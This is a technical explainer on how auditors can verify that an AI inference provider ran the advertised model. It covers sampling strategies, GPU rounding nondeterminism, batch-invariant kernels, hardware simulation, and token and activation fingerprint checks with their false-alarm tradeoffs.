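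Because the commitments cover every boundary, a suspicious auditor can later ask for proofs of more chunks, up to all of them, as long as the provider has kept the underlying numbers.

### Whole answers, passages or layers

Lim and Yong sample parts of the model, but an auditor can also sample whole answers or passages within an answer. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) sample passages. A model generates each token from the text before it, so the auditor can feed in the prompt and the answer up to the chosen passage, regenerate only that passage and compare it with the original. In their test with a version of Llama 3, a 792-token answer took 32 seconds to generate, while regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds.

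They share the work among several checkers, each of whom draws passages independently. If an answer has k passages, f of them bad, and each of q checkers draws r, then

detection probability = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 passages, two of them bad, ten checkers who each test one passage have a 65% chance of finding a bad one. If each tests two, the chance rises to 88%. Some of this effort goes to waste because the checkers may draw the same passages. A single auditor who drew ten different passages would have a 76% chance, and one who drew 20 would have checked the whole answer.

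Checking single passages instead of whole answers saves more work when the errors are spread throughout each bad answer. Suppose that 1% of answers are bad and each answer has 20 equal passages. If the provider used the wrong model for the whole of each bad answer, and one passage is long enough to reveal it, the auditor can test one passage from each of 299 random answers and have a 95% chance of detection, while regenerating only a twentieth of the text in those answers. If only one passage in each bad answer is wrong, a random passage has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being bad. The auditor then needs to test about 6,000 passages for the same chance of detection, which is about as much text as 299 full answers.

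The same arithmetic applies to sampling layers. If the producer ran a smaller model than the one advertised, most or all of the chunks would be wrong and almost any sample would reveal it, but a single altered chunk would usually go undetected. Checking layers also requires a more detailed record, because the producer has to commit to internal numbers that the customer never sees, while checking passages requires only the text and the usual settings.

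Checking parts of a task can miss an error in how they are combined. Dallachiesa and colleagues give the example of a producer hired to find a list of prime numbers and add them up. If it finds every prime correctly but reports the wrong total, it will pass any check of the individual primes. They therefore also recompute some whole tasks, chosen at random.

### Uniform, stratified and risk-weighted draws

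In a uniform draw, every output has the same chance of selection, as all the formulas so far assume. A stratified draw divides the record into groups and takes a set number from each. The audit misses the problem only if it misses in every group, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

where p₁ is the failure share in the first group, n₁ is the number drawn from it, and so on.

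Suppose new servers produce 100,000 of a provider's million daily answers, and the auditor takes 200 of its 300 reruns from them. If the day's 1,000 bad answers all came from the new servers, the auditor has an 87% chance of detecting at least one, compared with 26% if it drew all 300 uniformly from the day's answers. If the bad answers all came from the old servers, its chance is 11%.

Risk weighting gives each output its own chance of selection, rᵢ. If the draws are independent, the detection probability is 1 minus the product of (1 − rᵢ) over all the bad outputs. Lin and Zhang set a new worker's audit rate by how many jobs that worker has done so far. With their example settings, the auditor always reruns a new worker's first two jobs, and reruns the tenth with a probability of about 22% and the hundredth with about 2%.

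Xia and colleagues tested a mixture of the two methods on training runs. They scored each step by how unusual its reported figures were, namely the change in the model's error and the size of the change to its weights. In a run of 200 steps, eight of the ten draws came from the 30 highest-scoring steps, and the other two came from everything not yet drawn. The chance of missing all the bad steps is the chance that the first eight draws miss multiplied by the chance that the last two miss. With five bad steps, the result depends on how many of them score highly:

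| Method | Bad steps among the 30 highest-scoring | Chance of drawing a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any number | 22.8% |
| Score-based | 0 of 5 | 5.2% |
| Score-based | 1 of 5 | 30.5% |
| Score-based | 3 of 5 | 64.0% |

In real runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores worked well for finding steps trained at four times the agreed learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights). Three of the five such steps were among the top 30 in all three runs. Steps in which the provider had skipped the update were much harder to find. None of the five were in the top 30 in two runs, and only one was in the third.

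The effect on the auditor's workload was just as uneven. On a smaller model, Xia and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of drawing a bad step. When five steps used the wrong learning rate, the score-based method needed 12 draws instead of 37, which cut the median audit time by 49%. When ten did, it needed 6 draws instead of 20, which cut the time by 67%. But when five updates were skipped, it needed 46 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer. They set these sample sizes using the locations of the bad steps, which a real auditor would not know.

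The scores also rely on figures that the producer reports. Committing to these figures prevents the producer from changing them later but doesn't make them true. When Xia and colleagues gave the bad steps ordinary-looking figures, none of those steps ranked highly, and the auditor needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for a uniform sample. Some of the draws should therefore always be uniform, so that every record has a chance of selection. In this scheme, rounding can leave no uniform draws when the sample is very small.

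When some outputs were more likely to be selected than others, an auditor estimating the overall failure share has to weight each sampled output in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Otherwise, the most heavily sampled groups will count too much in the estimate.

### Audits that look like ordinary requests

Drawing the sample from real traffic requires a complete record and access to customers' private prompts. The scheme of Guo and colleagues avoids both requirements by having the auditor pose as an ordinary customer and write the prompts. The auditor reveals that the request was a test, and asks the provider for proof, only after receiving the answer. By then, the provider has already committed to the logits from which it chose each token, so it can't go back and run the right model.

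The audit then measures the share of failures among requests like the auditor's. If the auditor sends only short questions, a fault that affects long documents will never appear in the sample. The method also depends on Guo and colleagues' assumption that the provider cannot recognise the auditor. If it can, a clean result is no evidence about the answers other customers get.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to the machines that do the checking. Live jobs and checking jobs arrive in the same format through the same interface, so a worker can't tell when it is checking another worker's output and cut corners only then. Lin and Zhang's marketplace doesn't need to disguise its checks, because the worker has already delivered the answer when the beacon number selects the job. However, the service has to keep customers' prompts and let an auditor read the ones selected.

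## Rerunning a model so that it gives the same result

After drawing an answer, the auditor runs the model again. The same model often gives different text for the same prompt, even when it is set to always take the most probable token rather than choose at random. A difference between the rerun and the recorded answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean a fault.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, describe sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3 235B, with random choice switched off. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd.

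### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right. It rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it instead adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change the result, using 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit number format common in AI. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but at that size the format can hold only multiples of 32. The result rounds back to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0.

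A language model computes each of its internal numbers by adding thousands of products. The chip splits each long sum into parts, adds the parts on different cores at the same time, and combines the partial sums, so the rounding depends on how the sum is split.

The answers vary because the load on the server changes, according to the Thinking Machines post, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. A more common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The order would matter if the chip used atomic additions, in which several cores add to the same stored number, each as soon as it is ready, but the post points out that a typical pass through a language model contains no atomic additions.

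A customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size changes from moment to moment. The serving program uses the batch size to pick a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and to set how the kernel splits its sums. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the kernel divides each sum among several cores, which can change the result.

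In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, using the serving program SGLang with its standard settings. The text of the response changed with the load for 790 problems, and the final answer changed for 33. Accuracy stayed at about 94% throughout, so the service was working normally, but an auditor who required identical text could have raised false alarms on up to 60% of the answers.

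Software versions matter because a new version of a library may contain different kernels or choose between them differently. The chip matters because its multiplication circuits add numbers in fixed groups. Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's A100 takes 16 products at a time and adds the first eight to the running total before the other eight, while the newer H100 adds all 16 at once. Suppose 65,504 and −65,504 are in the first eight and 0.001 is in the other eight. On the A100, the large numbers cancel before 0.001 is added, so the total is 0.001. On the H100, 0.001 is dropped because it is so much smaller than the numbers it is added with, so the total is 0.

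Most rounding differences don't change the chosen token, but one can when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case to the 280th step of an answer, where a token's logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625. That is the smallest difference between numbers of that size in the 16-bit format used, but it gave a different token the highest logit. Each token depends on the text before it, so the two answers diverged from there.

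### Fixing the order of operations

One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for a given request in the same order whatever the batch size. Horace He and colleagues wrote such kernels for the three operations that involve long sums. For two of them, matrix multiplication and a step that rescales the model's internal numbers, splitting the sums the same way for every batch size is enough.

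The third operation, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. The kernel has to split these sums into pieces of a fixed size and let the number of pieces vary. In an example from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the kernel always divides a 6,000-token text into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. Servers often process a long prompt in several passes, and they must now avoid cutting it in the middle of a piece.

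With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers in the Thinking Machines test were identical.

If the model chooses tokens at random, the random numbers must not depend on the batch either. LMSYS therefore gave each request its own seed. But Xin and colleagues found that a later version of SGLang still gave different text when another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

Batch-invariant kernels are usually said to reduce throughput by about 20%. That figure comes from the Thinking Machines post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, where it applies only to matrix multiplication, compared with Nvidia's standard library. In the post's whole-system test, a job took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones, or 62% longer. LMSYS soon reduced the average slowdown to 34% in its own tests, but still recommended the method mainly for debugging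 and reproducing results.

The kernels that make an exact rerun possible slow down every request in the batch, even if only one needs to be reproducible. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests, one of which had to be reproducible. Switching the whole batch to the slower kernels cut total throughput by 56%.

More recent systems have less overhead. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Keeping each text's attention sums on one part of the chip fixes their order, but it can leave much of the chip idle when only a few texts remain. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel that spreads each of the last texts over several parts of the chip and adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

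Xin and colleagues measured the overhead of their own system, Detent. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the batch affects the result only through the choice of kernel and its settings. Detent tunes the few values on which that choice depends for the expected traffic, then fixes them. On two models, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard settings, though the worst results came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. One test took about four times as long when Detent was tuned for the wrong kind of traffic as when it was tuned for the right kind.

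Another option is to keep the ordinary kernels and always give them batches of the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with empty slots. Qi and colleagues pad each prompt to a set width and fix the number of requests in the batch. Their method took 5% to 7% longer to run than standard vLLM, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long as standard vLLM. The reruns match only if they use the original batch size, so the auditor has to know that size.

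### Recording the conditions and repeating them

A provider can also leave its server unchanged and record the conditions under which it produced each answer, so that the auditor can recreate them. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tested this approach in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*.

Cankaya ran vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia chips without turning on any options that force repeatable results. The models included versions of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM at several levels of numerical precision, and most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. To compare text generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed the same tokens to each run so that one changed token could not throw off the rest of the comparison. Cankaya compared token probabilities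 and, where the software exposed them, the models' internal numbers, which is stricter than comparing text.

Repeated runs matched bit for bit when Cankaya held these conditions fixed:

- the chip model
- the software, including the versions of the serving program and Nvidia's libraries, and the attention kernel
- the number format of the weights and the kernel that unpacks them
- the number of chips sharing the arithmetic within each layer
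- the batch size

In one set of tests, Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven chip types and found no difference between runs on the same type. Changing one condition at a time gave these results:

| What changed between runs | Did the results match bit for bit? |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same chip model | Yes |
| H100 to H200 | Yes |
| A100 to H100, L40S or A40 | No |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, version 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | Yes |
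| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 | No, internal numbers differed by 1% to 5% |
| Whole layers spread over one, two or four chips | Yes |
| Text of the other requests in the batch | Yes |
| Number of other requests in the batch | Usually not |

The record needs to name the specific chip, not just its generation. Nvidia's A100 and A40 are both Ampere chips, but they gave different results.

Batch size affected the results irregularly. During generation, batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results. When the model was processing a prompt, batch size had no effect once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

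The only true randomness Cankaya found came from atomic additions in some kernels for models whose weights are stored as integers to save memory. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave identical results every time with the Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used a kernel with atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Kimi K2 Thinking also failed to repeat exactly, which Cankaya attributes to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights.

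There may be other sources of variation. The changed logit that Qi and colleagues traced came from an H100 processing the same prompt repeatedly with a batch size of one. Four repeated runs did not all give the same text with Nvidia's default attention software, but they did when it was switched off. Qi and colleagues did not establish whether atomic additions were responsible. A provider should therefore check that its own setup gives identical results before promising this to an auditor.

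Most of the conditions on Cankaya's list rarely change, so the provider can record them once. Batch size changes constantly, so the provider has to log one whole number per step of generation. If the server reads new prompts and continues earlier answers in the same pass, as many do, the provider also has to log the length of each text in the batch and whether the server was reading or continuing it.

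The text of the other requests made no difference in these tests, so an auditor could fill the batch with dummy text without seeing other customers' prompts. This doesn't work for every model. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit formats compute a single scaling factor from the whole batch, so one customer's text can affect another's result.

According to Cankaya, ordinary kernels can help reveal undeclared requests that batch-invariant kernels would hide. The paper is about verifying agreements between rival countries to restrain AI development. Under such an agreement, the owner of a data centre might secretly process extra requests alongside the declared ones. With ordinary kernels, the larger batch usually changes the rounding, so an exact rerun would expose the false report. Some extra requests could still go undetected, because some batch sizes give identical results.

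### Imitating the chip in software

An auditor who doesn't have the producer's type of chip can try to reproduce its rounding in software. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's multiplication circuits round by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. In one test, two large products cancelled out, and the researchers shrank a third, tiny product until it vanished from the total. This showed how many digits the circuit keeps. Other tests showed the order of addition and that the circuits cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

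From these results they built Hawkeye, a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips bit for bit in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. They left simulating whole models to later work.

Cankaya went further and simulated every operation in a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Besides matrix multiplication, the simulator had to reproduce the chips' special circuits for functions such as exponentials, whose results differ slightly from the official standard for computer arithmetic. For the exponential, Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. The simulator also has to add numbers in the same order as the kernel that Nvidia's library would pick for each multiplication.

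The simulator covers the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. On all four, it exactly reproduced every number in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In the attention part, all 71 million numbers matched when it simulated an A100 processing a 4,000-token text. A full pass through the model's 36 layers also matched on the A100. The exception was a 100-token text on an H100, where 38% of the numbers in one multiplication were wrong because Nvidia's library had used a kernel whose workings are not public. The problem disappeared at 250 tokens and above.

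Simulation is slow. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, rerunning a 6,000-token exchange with a model with 8 billion weights would take about ten hours. Badash and colleagues had not optimised the code, and they note that an auditor needs to reproduce each computation only once.

### Why checking a finished text is faster

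A model generates an answer one token at a time, but an auditor already has the whole answer and can feed it to the model along with the prompt. The model then computes the logits at every position in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. At each position, the auditor checks whether those logits, together with any random numbers from the seed, produce the recorded token.

The saving can be large. In a test by Qi and colleagues on a model with 8 billion weights, the chip took 67 milliseconds to read four prompts and 1,214 milliseconds to generate 64 tokens for each. Reading all four prompts took about as long as adding three or four tokens to each answer.

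This method also stops one changed token from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the rerun produces a different token at position 280, the auditor notes the mismatch and still feeds the model the recorded token to compute position 281.

However, reading a text in one pass can change the rounding. Xin and colleagues explain that if a server reads a 100-token prompt and then generates 50 tokens, the attention kernel groups the numbers differently than if it reads all 150 at once. In their tests with standard software, recomputing answers in one pass matched the original probabilities exactly for between 1% and 48% of tokens. With Detent, they rechecked 512 answers from each of three models, and every one matched bit for bit.

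An auditor who relies on recorded conditions can't get both this speed and an exact match. To reproduce the original rounding, the auditor must process the answer one token at a time with the recorded batch sizes, which takes about as long as generating it did. When Cankaya tried the faster method on the same type of chip, it introduced differences large enough to hide the effect of batch size. An auditor who wants the speed without batch-invariant kernels has to accept a close match and use statistics to decide how close is enough.

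### Different chips, secret weights and live data

Batch-invariant kernels don't ensure that different types of chip give the same result. Xin and colleagues guarantee exact results only for the same model and settings on the same kind of setup, and even changing the number of chips that share each layer can change the result. A provider that uses several types of chip has to record which type handled each request. The auditor then needs access to every type or a simulator for each, and the simulators described above cover only some of Nvidia's chips.

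An auditor also needs the model's exact weights, in the number format the provider used. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Qwen3, but companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so their customers can't rerun an answer themselves. A separate team inside the company could do it, or an outside auditor given access to the weights, but customers would have to trust their report.

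Agents are harder still to rerun because they use information that changes. A web search made on Monday may return different pages on Friday, and the model's answer may change for good reason. Repeating a tool call can also do harm if it sends a message or makes a payment. The producer therefore needs to record what each tool returned and commit to it with the rest of the request, as *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The auditor can then give the model the recorded results instead of calling the tools again. This tests how the model responded to the results, but it can't show that the tools really returned them.

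Small rounding differences can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a tool and found that changing the batch shape changed the model's tool call in two of them. If a rerun makes a call that the original agent never made, the record has no result to return, so the rerun can't continue. The auditor can avoid this by rerunning each step from the recorded conversation up to that point, instead of letting the agent run on its own from the start.

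## Comparing results when a rerun differs slightly

If an auditor can rerun a computation exactly, any difference from the recorded result shows that something went wrong. If the rerun is only approximate, a small difference may be harmless rounding, so the auditor has to allow for it and may mistake a small fault for rounding.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied this problem in a related check, which tests whether a quantized copy of a model (one that stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory) came from the original. A single different byte proves tampering only if every honest conversion gives the same file. If honest conversions can differ because compilers round differently, the auditor needs a statistical test. Liu and Tsai's test could miss random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and the amount it could miss grew with the range of compilers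 and chips that the auditor had to allow for. It also failed to detect a carefully placed edit.

A check that uses a tolerance can pass a bad output, which is a miss, or flag a good one, which is a false alarm. Widening the tolerance causes more misses but fewer false alarms.

### How misses increase the sample size

If the check flags only a fraction d of the bad outputs it sees, p × d replaces p in the earlier formulas, because that is the chance that a randomly drawn output is both bad and flagged. The sample size for a detection probability C becomes

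n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p × d)

In the earlier example from Guo and colleagues, with 10% of requests bad and 1% of those flagged, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 audits. A check that misses 99 out of 100 bad outputs is therefore still usable if the auditor can run about a hundred times as many audits as a perfect check would need.

The formula uses the same d for every bad output. In practice, a check may catch one kind of fault often and another kind never. If d is zero for some fault, no number of audits will find it.

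### How false alarms add up

The example also assumes that the check never flags a good output. If it flags a fraction a of good outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in n audits of an honest provider is 1 − (1 − a)^n, which is at most n × a. With 3,000 audits a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest provider would have a 95% chance of being flagged at least once a day. The cheating provider in the example has the same chance, so the auditor could not use a flag to distinguish between them. To keep an honest provider's risk of being flagged below 1% over 3,000 audits, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 1 in 300,000.

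If a check has more false alarms than that, the auditor can count the flags and test whether there are more than an honest provider would produce. This works, but finding rare cheating then takes many more audits. Suppose a check flags half of all bad outputs and 1% of good ones. In 1,000 audits, an honest provider would collect about 10 flags, and a provider that cheats on 1% of requests would collect about 15. Either count could easily be off by three or four. The auditor would need roughly 5,500 audits for a 95% chance of catching the cheat and a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. If the provider cheated on only 0.1% of requests, the auditor would need roughly 460,000. Without false alarms, 600 and 6,000 audits would be enough.

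*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves how the number of queries an audit needs grows as cheating becomes rarer, when the auditor sees only the text of the answers. The auditor asks a service for random numbers and looks for replies that the advertised model would rarely give. If the auditor almost never flags honest replies, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of requests diverted to another model. If honest and dishonest replies overlap, it grows in proportion to 1/p², so cheating that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many queries. For commercial models with clearly different reply patterns, Zhang and colleagues found growth close to 1/p. About 8 queries were typically enough to tell an honest service from one that diverted 40% of requests, and about 64 when it diverted 5%.

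### Replaying the text with the same seed

An auditor who has the model's weights can do better than counting mismatched answers. Token-DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues developed, scores every token:

1. The auditor replays the finished answer in one pass with the recorded seed and finds the token with the highest total of logit and random number at each position.
2. If the answer contains that token, the score is 0. If it contains a different one, the score is the gap between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
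3. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a limit set from honest runs.

In the earlier example, "cat" had a total of 4.3 and "dog" had 4.7, so if the answer contains "cat", that token scores 0.4. Rounding often explains a gap of 0.01 but rarely one of 0.4. When Llama 3.1 8B ran as claimed on the same type of chip as the auditor's, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12. When its weights were quantized to 4 bits, at least one in 100 scored above 1.

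The size of the gap matters because counting matching tokens does little to distinguish honest runs from runs with 4-bit weights. Across three models and several combinations of chip and software, honest runs matched the auditor's tokens 95% to 100% of the time, while runs with 4-bit weights matched 92% to 93% of the time.

Knowing the seed also makes the method hard to evade. Without it, an auditor can check only whether the tokens were, on average, about as probable as they should be. Karvonen and colleagues evaded that simpler test by adjusting a quantized model's temperature, the setting that controls how much the random numbers affect the choice of token, until the average was in the expected range. Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

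They report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores higher than a batch from an honest one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. This measure covers every possible limit, including limits that would cause many false alarms, so they also give a version restricted to limits that flag at most 1% of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B, the hardest of their three models, the results were:

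| Fault | Tokens in the batch | AUC | AUC with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data in 8 bits | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Stored attention data in 8 bits | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

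A single answer of 300 tokens is therefore nearly enough to detect 4-bit weights, but detecting subtler changes takes thousands of tokens. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for routine use, because an auditor who tested 300 batches a day would flag about three honest ones. Pooling the tokens into fewer, larger batches avoids this, but the auditor then learns only that something in a batch was wrong, and a provider that cheats on a few answers can hide them among the correct ones.

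The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from a mix of setups. When the provider and the auditor both used H200 chips and the same software, about 99.9% of Qwen3-30B's tokens matched, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. On A100 chips, the match rate fell to 97%, and with a different serving program it fell to 95%. When Karvonen and colleagues counted that program's output as honest too, they could no longer reliably detect attention data stored in 8 bits. As in Liu and Tsai's study, each extra setup the auditor accepts lets a dishonest provider deviate further without being detected.

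### Bugs that affect one token in a hundred

Quantization shifts every token's logits slightly, so a test based on averages is well suited to detecting it. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that affects only 1% of tokens. For those tokens, the program picked at random, ignoring the logits, from either the top two or the top 32 candidates.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR found both versions of the bug with fairly small batches. On Qwen3-30B, averaging did worse than the simpler probability test on the 32-candidate bug and failed to detect the two-candidate bug. That bug often picks the token the model would have chosen anyway, and honest runs on A100 chips scored higher on average than the buggy runs on H200s.

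Setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before combining the scores solved the problem. With only the most extreme scores counted, the test detected the two-candidate bug perfectly from 10,000 tokens, even with false alarms limited to 1%. Tokens that the provider's settings should have ruled out probably explain the improvement, since they get the maximum score. They made up about 0.3% of the buggy output and about 0.1% or less of the honest output from the same serving program.

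No single way of combining the scores was best for every fault. Ignoring small gaps helps detect rare bugs but discards much of the evidence of quantization. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several methods together, which takes little extra work once the auditor has the scores. Each method adds false alarms, so the auditor has to set stricter limits to keep the total the same.

The simulated bug affected few tokens in each answer but appeared in nearly every answer. A 500-token answer would contain about five affected tokens, so 20 answers were enough to detect it. If the bug had affected only one answer in 1,000, a sample of 20 would almost always have missed it.

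### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

An auditor can't tell from a matching token how close the provider's logits were to their own. Even when the token is the same, the auditor can detect small differences by comparing the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in its last layer, too many to store for every answer, so the provider keeps a compressed version called a fingerprint.

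*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. The provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each consisting of an activation's position and value. The polynomial takes 258 bytes to store, while all the activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

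The auditor runs the finished text through the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and uses the polynomial to look up the provider's values at those positions. Computers store these values in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a string of digits. The text fails the audit if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ by too much where the exponents agree.

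In tests with different chips and attention programs, at most 28 exponents differed in honest runs. At least 125 differed when the provider used another model, and at least 67 when it added hidden instructions to the prompt. Ong and colleagues report no misses or false alarms. However, they chose the limits after studying the errors in some of the same honest runs, so fresh data would be a fairer test. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and an auditor might need the provider's exact hardware to tell the two apart.

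Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses activations with a random projection that the provider and the auditor each generate from a shared seed. The projection reduces thousands of activations to a short fingerprint of, for example, 8 or 32 numbers. Such projections roughly preserve distances, so if the original activations are far apart, their fingerprints will be too. The auditor measures the distance between the provider's fingerprint and its own, then averages it over several tokens.

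This method needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. On Qwen3-30B, two tokens detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 with at most 1% false alarms, and four tokens gave a perfect score. Sixteen tokens were enough to detect attention data stored in 8 bits. The fingerprints also took 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

Neither kind of fingerprint can show that the model wrote the text. A provider could have a small, cheap model write the answer, then run the advertised model over the finished text to produce genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating would still require paying to run the right model. But they estimate that a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes, so the provider could still save money. The same gap appeared in their tests when the provider used the wrong seed. Activation-DiFR did no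 better than chance at a 1% false-alarm rate, while Token-DiFR detected the error almost perfectly with 100 tokens. An auditor who wants to check both the model and how its words were sampled needs both methods.

### Measuring the distance from a full-precision model

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of closed models lack what these methods need. In IMMACULATE, a scheme by Guo and colleagues, the provider therefore does the recomputation itself and proves the result to the auditor.

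The provider first commits to a full-precision version of its model, which rounds much less than the version that serves customers. While answering a request, it commits to the logits used to choose each token. If the request turns out to be an audit, the provider reruns it at full precision but forces the model to choose the same tokens as before. At each token, the provider measures the distance between the original and recomputed probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

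Rounding rarely produces a large distance when a model runs as advertised. When Llama 3 70B ran at its advertised 16-bit precision, 0.017% of tokens had a distance above 0.1. The share rose to 1.7% in 8-bit arithmetic and to 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B replaced the 70B model. The check flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance.

Guo and colleagues chose both limits on calibration data. They considered only settings that flagged at least 5% of the quantized answers, and picked the one with the fewest expected false alarms. The low detection rates on new data are thus partly deliberate:

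| What the provider did | Share of bad answers flagged | Audits for 95% detection if 10% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ran Llama 3 70B in 8 bits | 5.3% to 9.7% | 560 |
| Ran Qwen3-32B in 8 bits | 1.3% to 3.6% | 2,300 |
| Ran Qwen3-30B in 8 bits | 2.0% to 5.0% | 1,500 |
| Ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite in 8 bits | 3.0% to 10.3% | 1,000 |
| Replaced Llama 3 70B with the 8B model | 42% to 99% | 70 |
| Replaced Qwen3-32B with the 14B model | 96% to 97% | 30 |

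The ranges cover three sets of questions. The last column applies the p × d formula to the lowest rate in each range, assuming that one flag is enough. Swapping in a smaller model is easy to catch on most questions, with rates of 95% and 99% on the two sets of factual questions, but the rate was only 42% on school mathematics problems.

### The price of avoiding false alarms

Guo and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at no more than 1 in 100,000 answers. With 3,000 audits a day, even this would produce a false alarm about once a month. They therefore reject a provider only if the auditor collects at least four flags in one day. Requiring more flags protects honest providers but lets more cheats through. For a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, with 1% of the bad answers flagged, the figures are:

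| Flags needed in a day | How often an honest provider fails | Chance of catching the cheat each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About once a month | 95% |
| 2 | About once in 6 years | 80% |
| 3 | About once in 600 years | 58% |
| 4 | About once in 80,000 years | 35% |

Requiring four flags lowers the chance of detecting cheating on a given day from 95% to 35%. If the cheating continues, the auditor still has a 95% chance of catching it within a week, and the chance that it goes undetected for a month is about two in a million. Requiring only two flags would seem better if the false-alarm rate really were 1 in 100,000.

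That false-alarm rate is an extrapolation. Guo and colleagues tested only a few thousand honest answers and saw no false alarms. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, and confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 the same way would take about 300,000. Guo and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model of extreme values to the highest scores among the honest answers and used it to calculate how often an honest answer would cross the limit.

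The result depends on the fitted curve holding far beyond the data. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, which the observed answers alone can't rule out, an honest provider would average three flags a day and fail the four-flag test 35% of the time, as often as the cheating provider. The estimates are also sensitive to the limits. Across the settings Guo and colleagues tried for Qwen3-32B, the detection rate rose from 0.44% to 5.1%, while the estimated false-alarm rate rose about 3,000-fold, to 6 in 100,000. An auditor could make the estimate more reliable by running many more honest answers through the check before accusing anyone.

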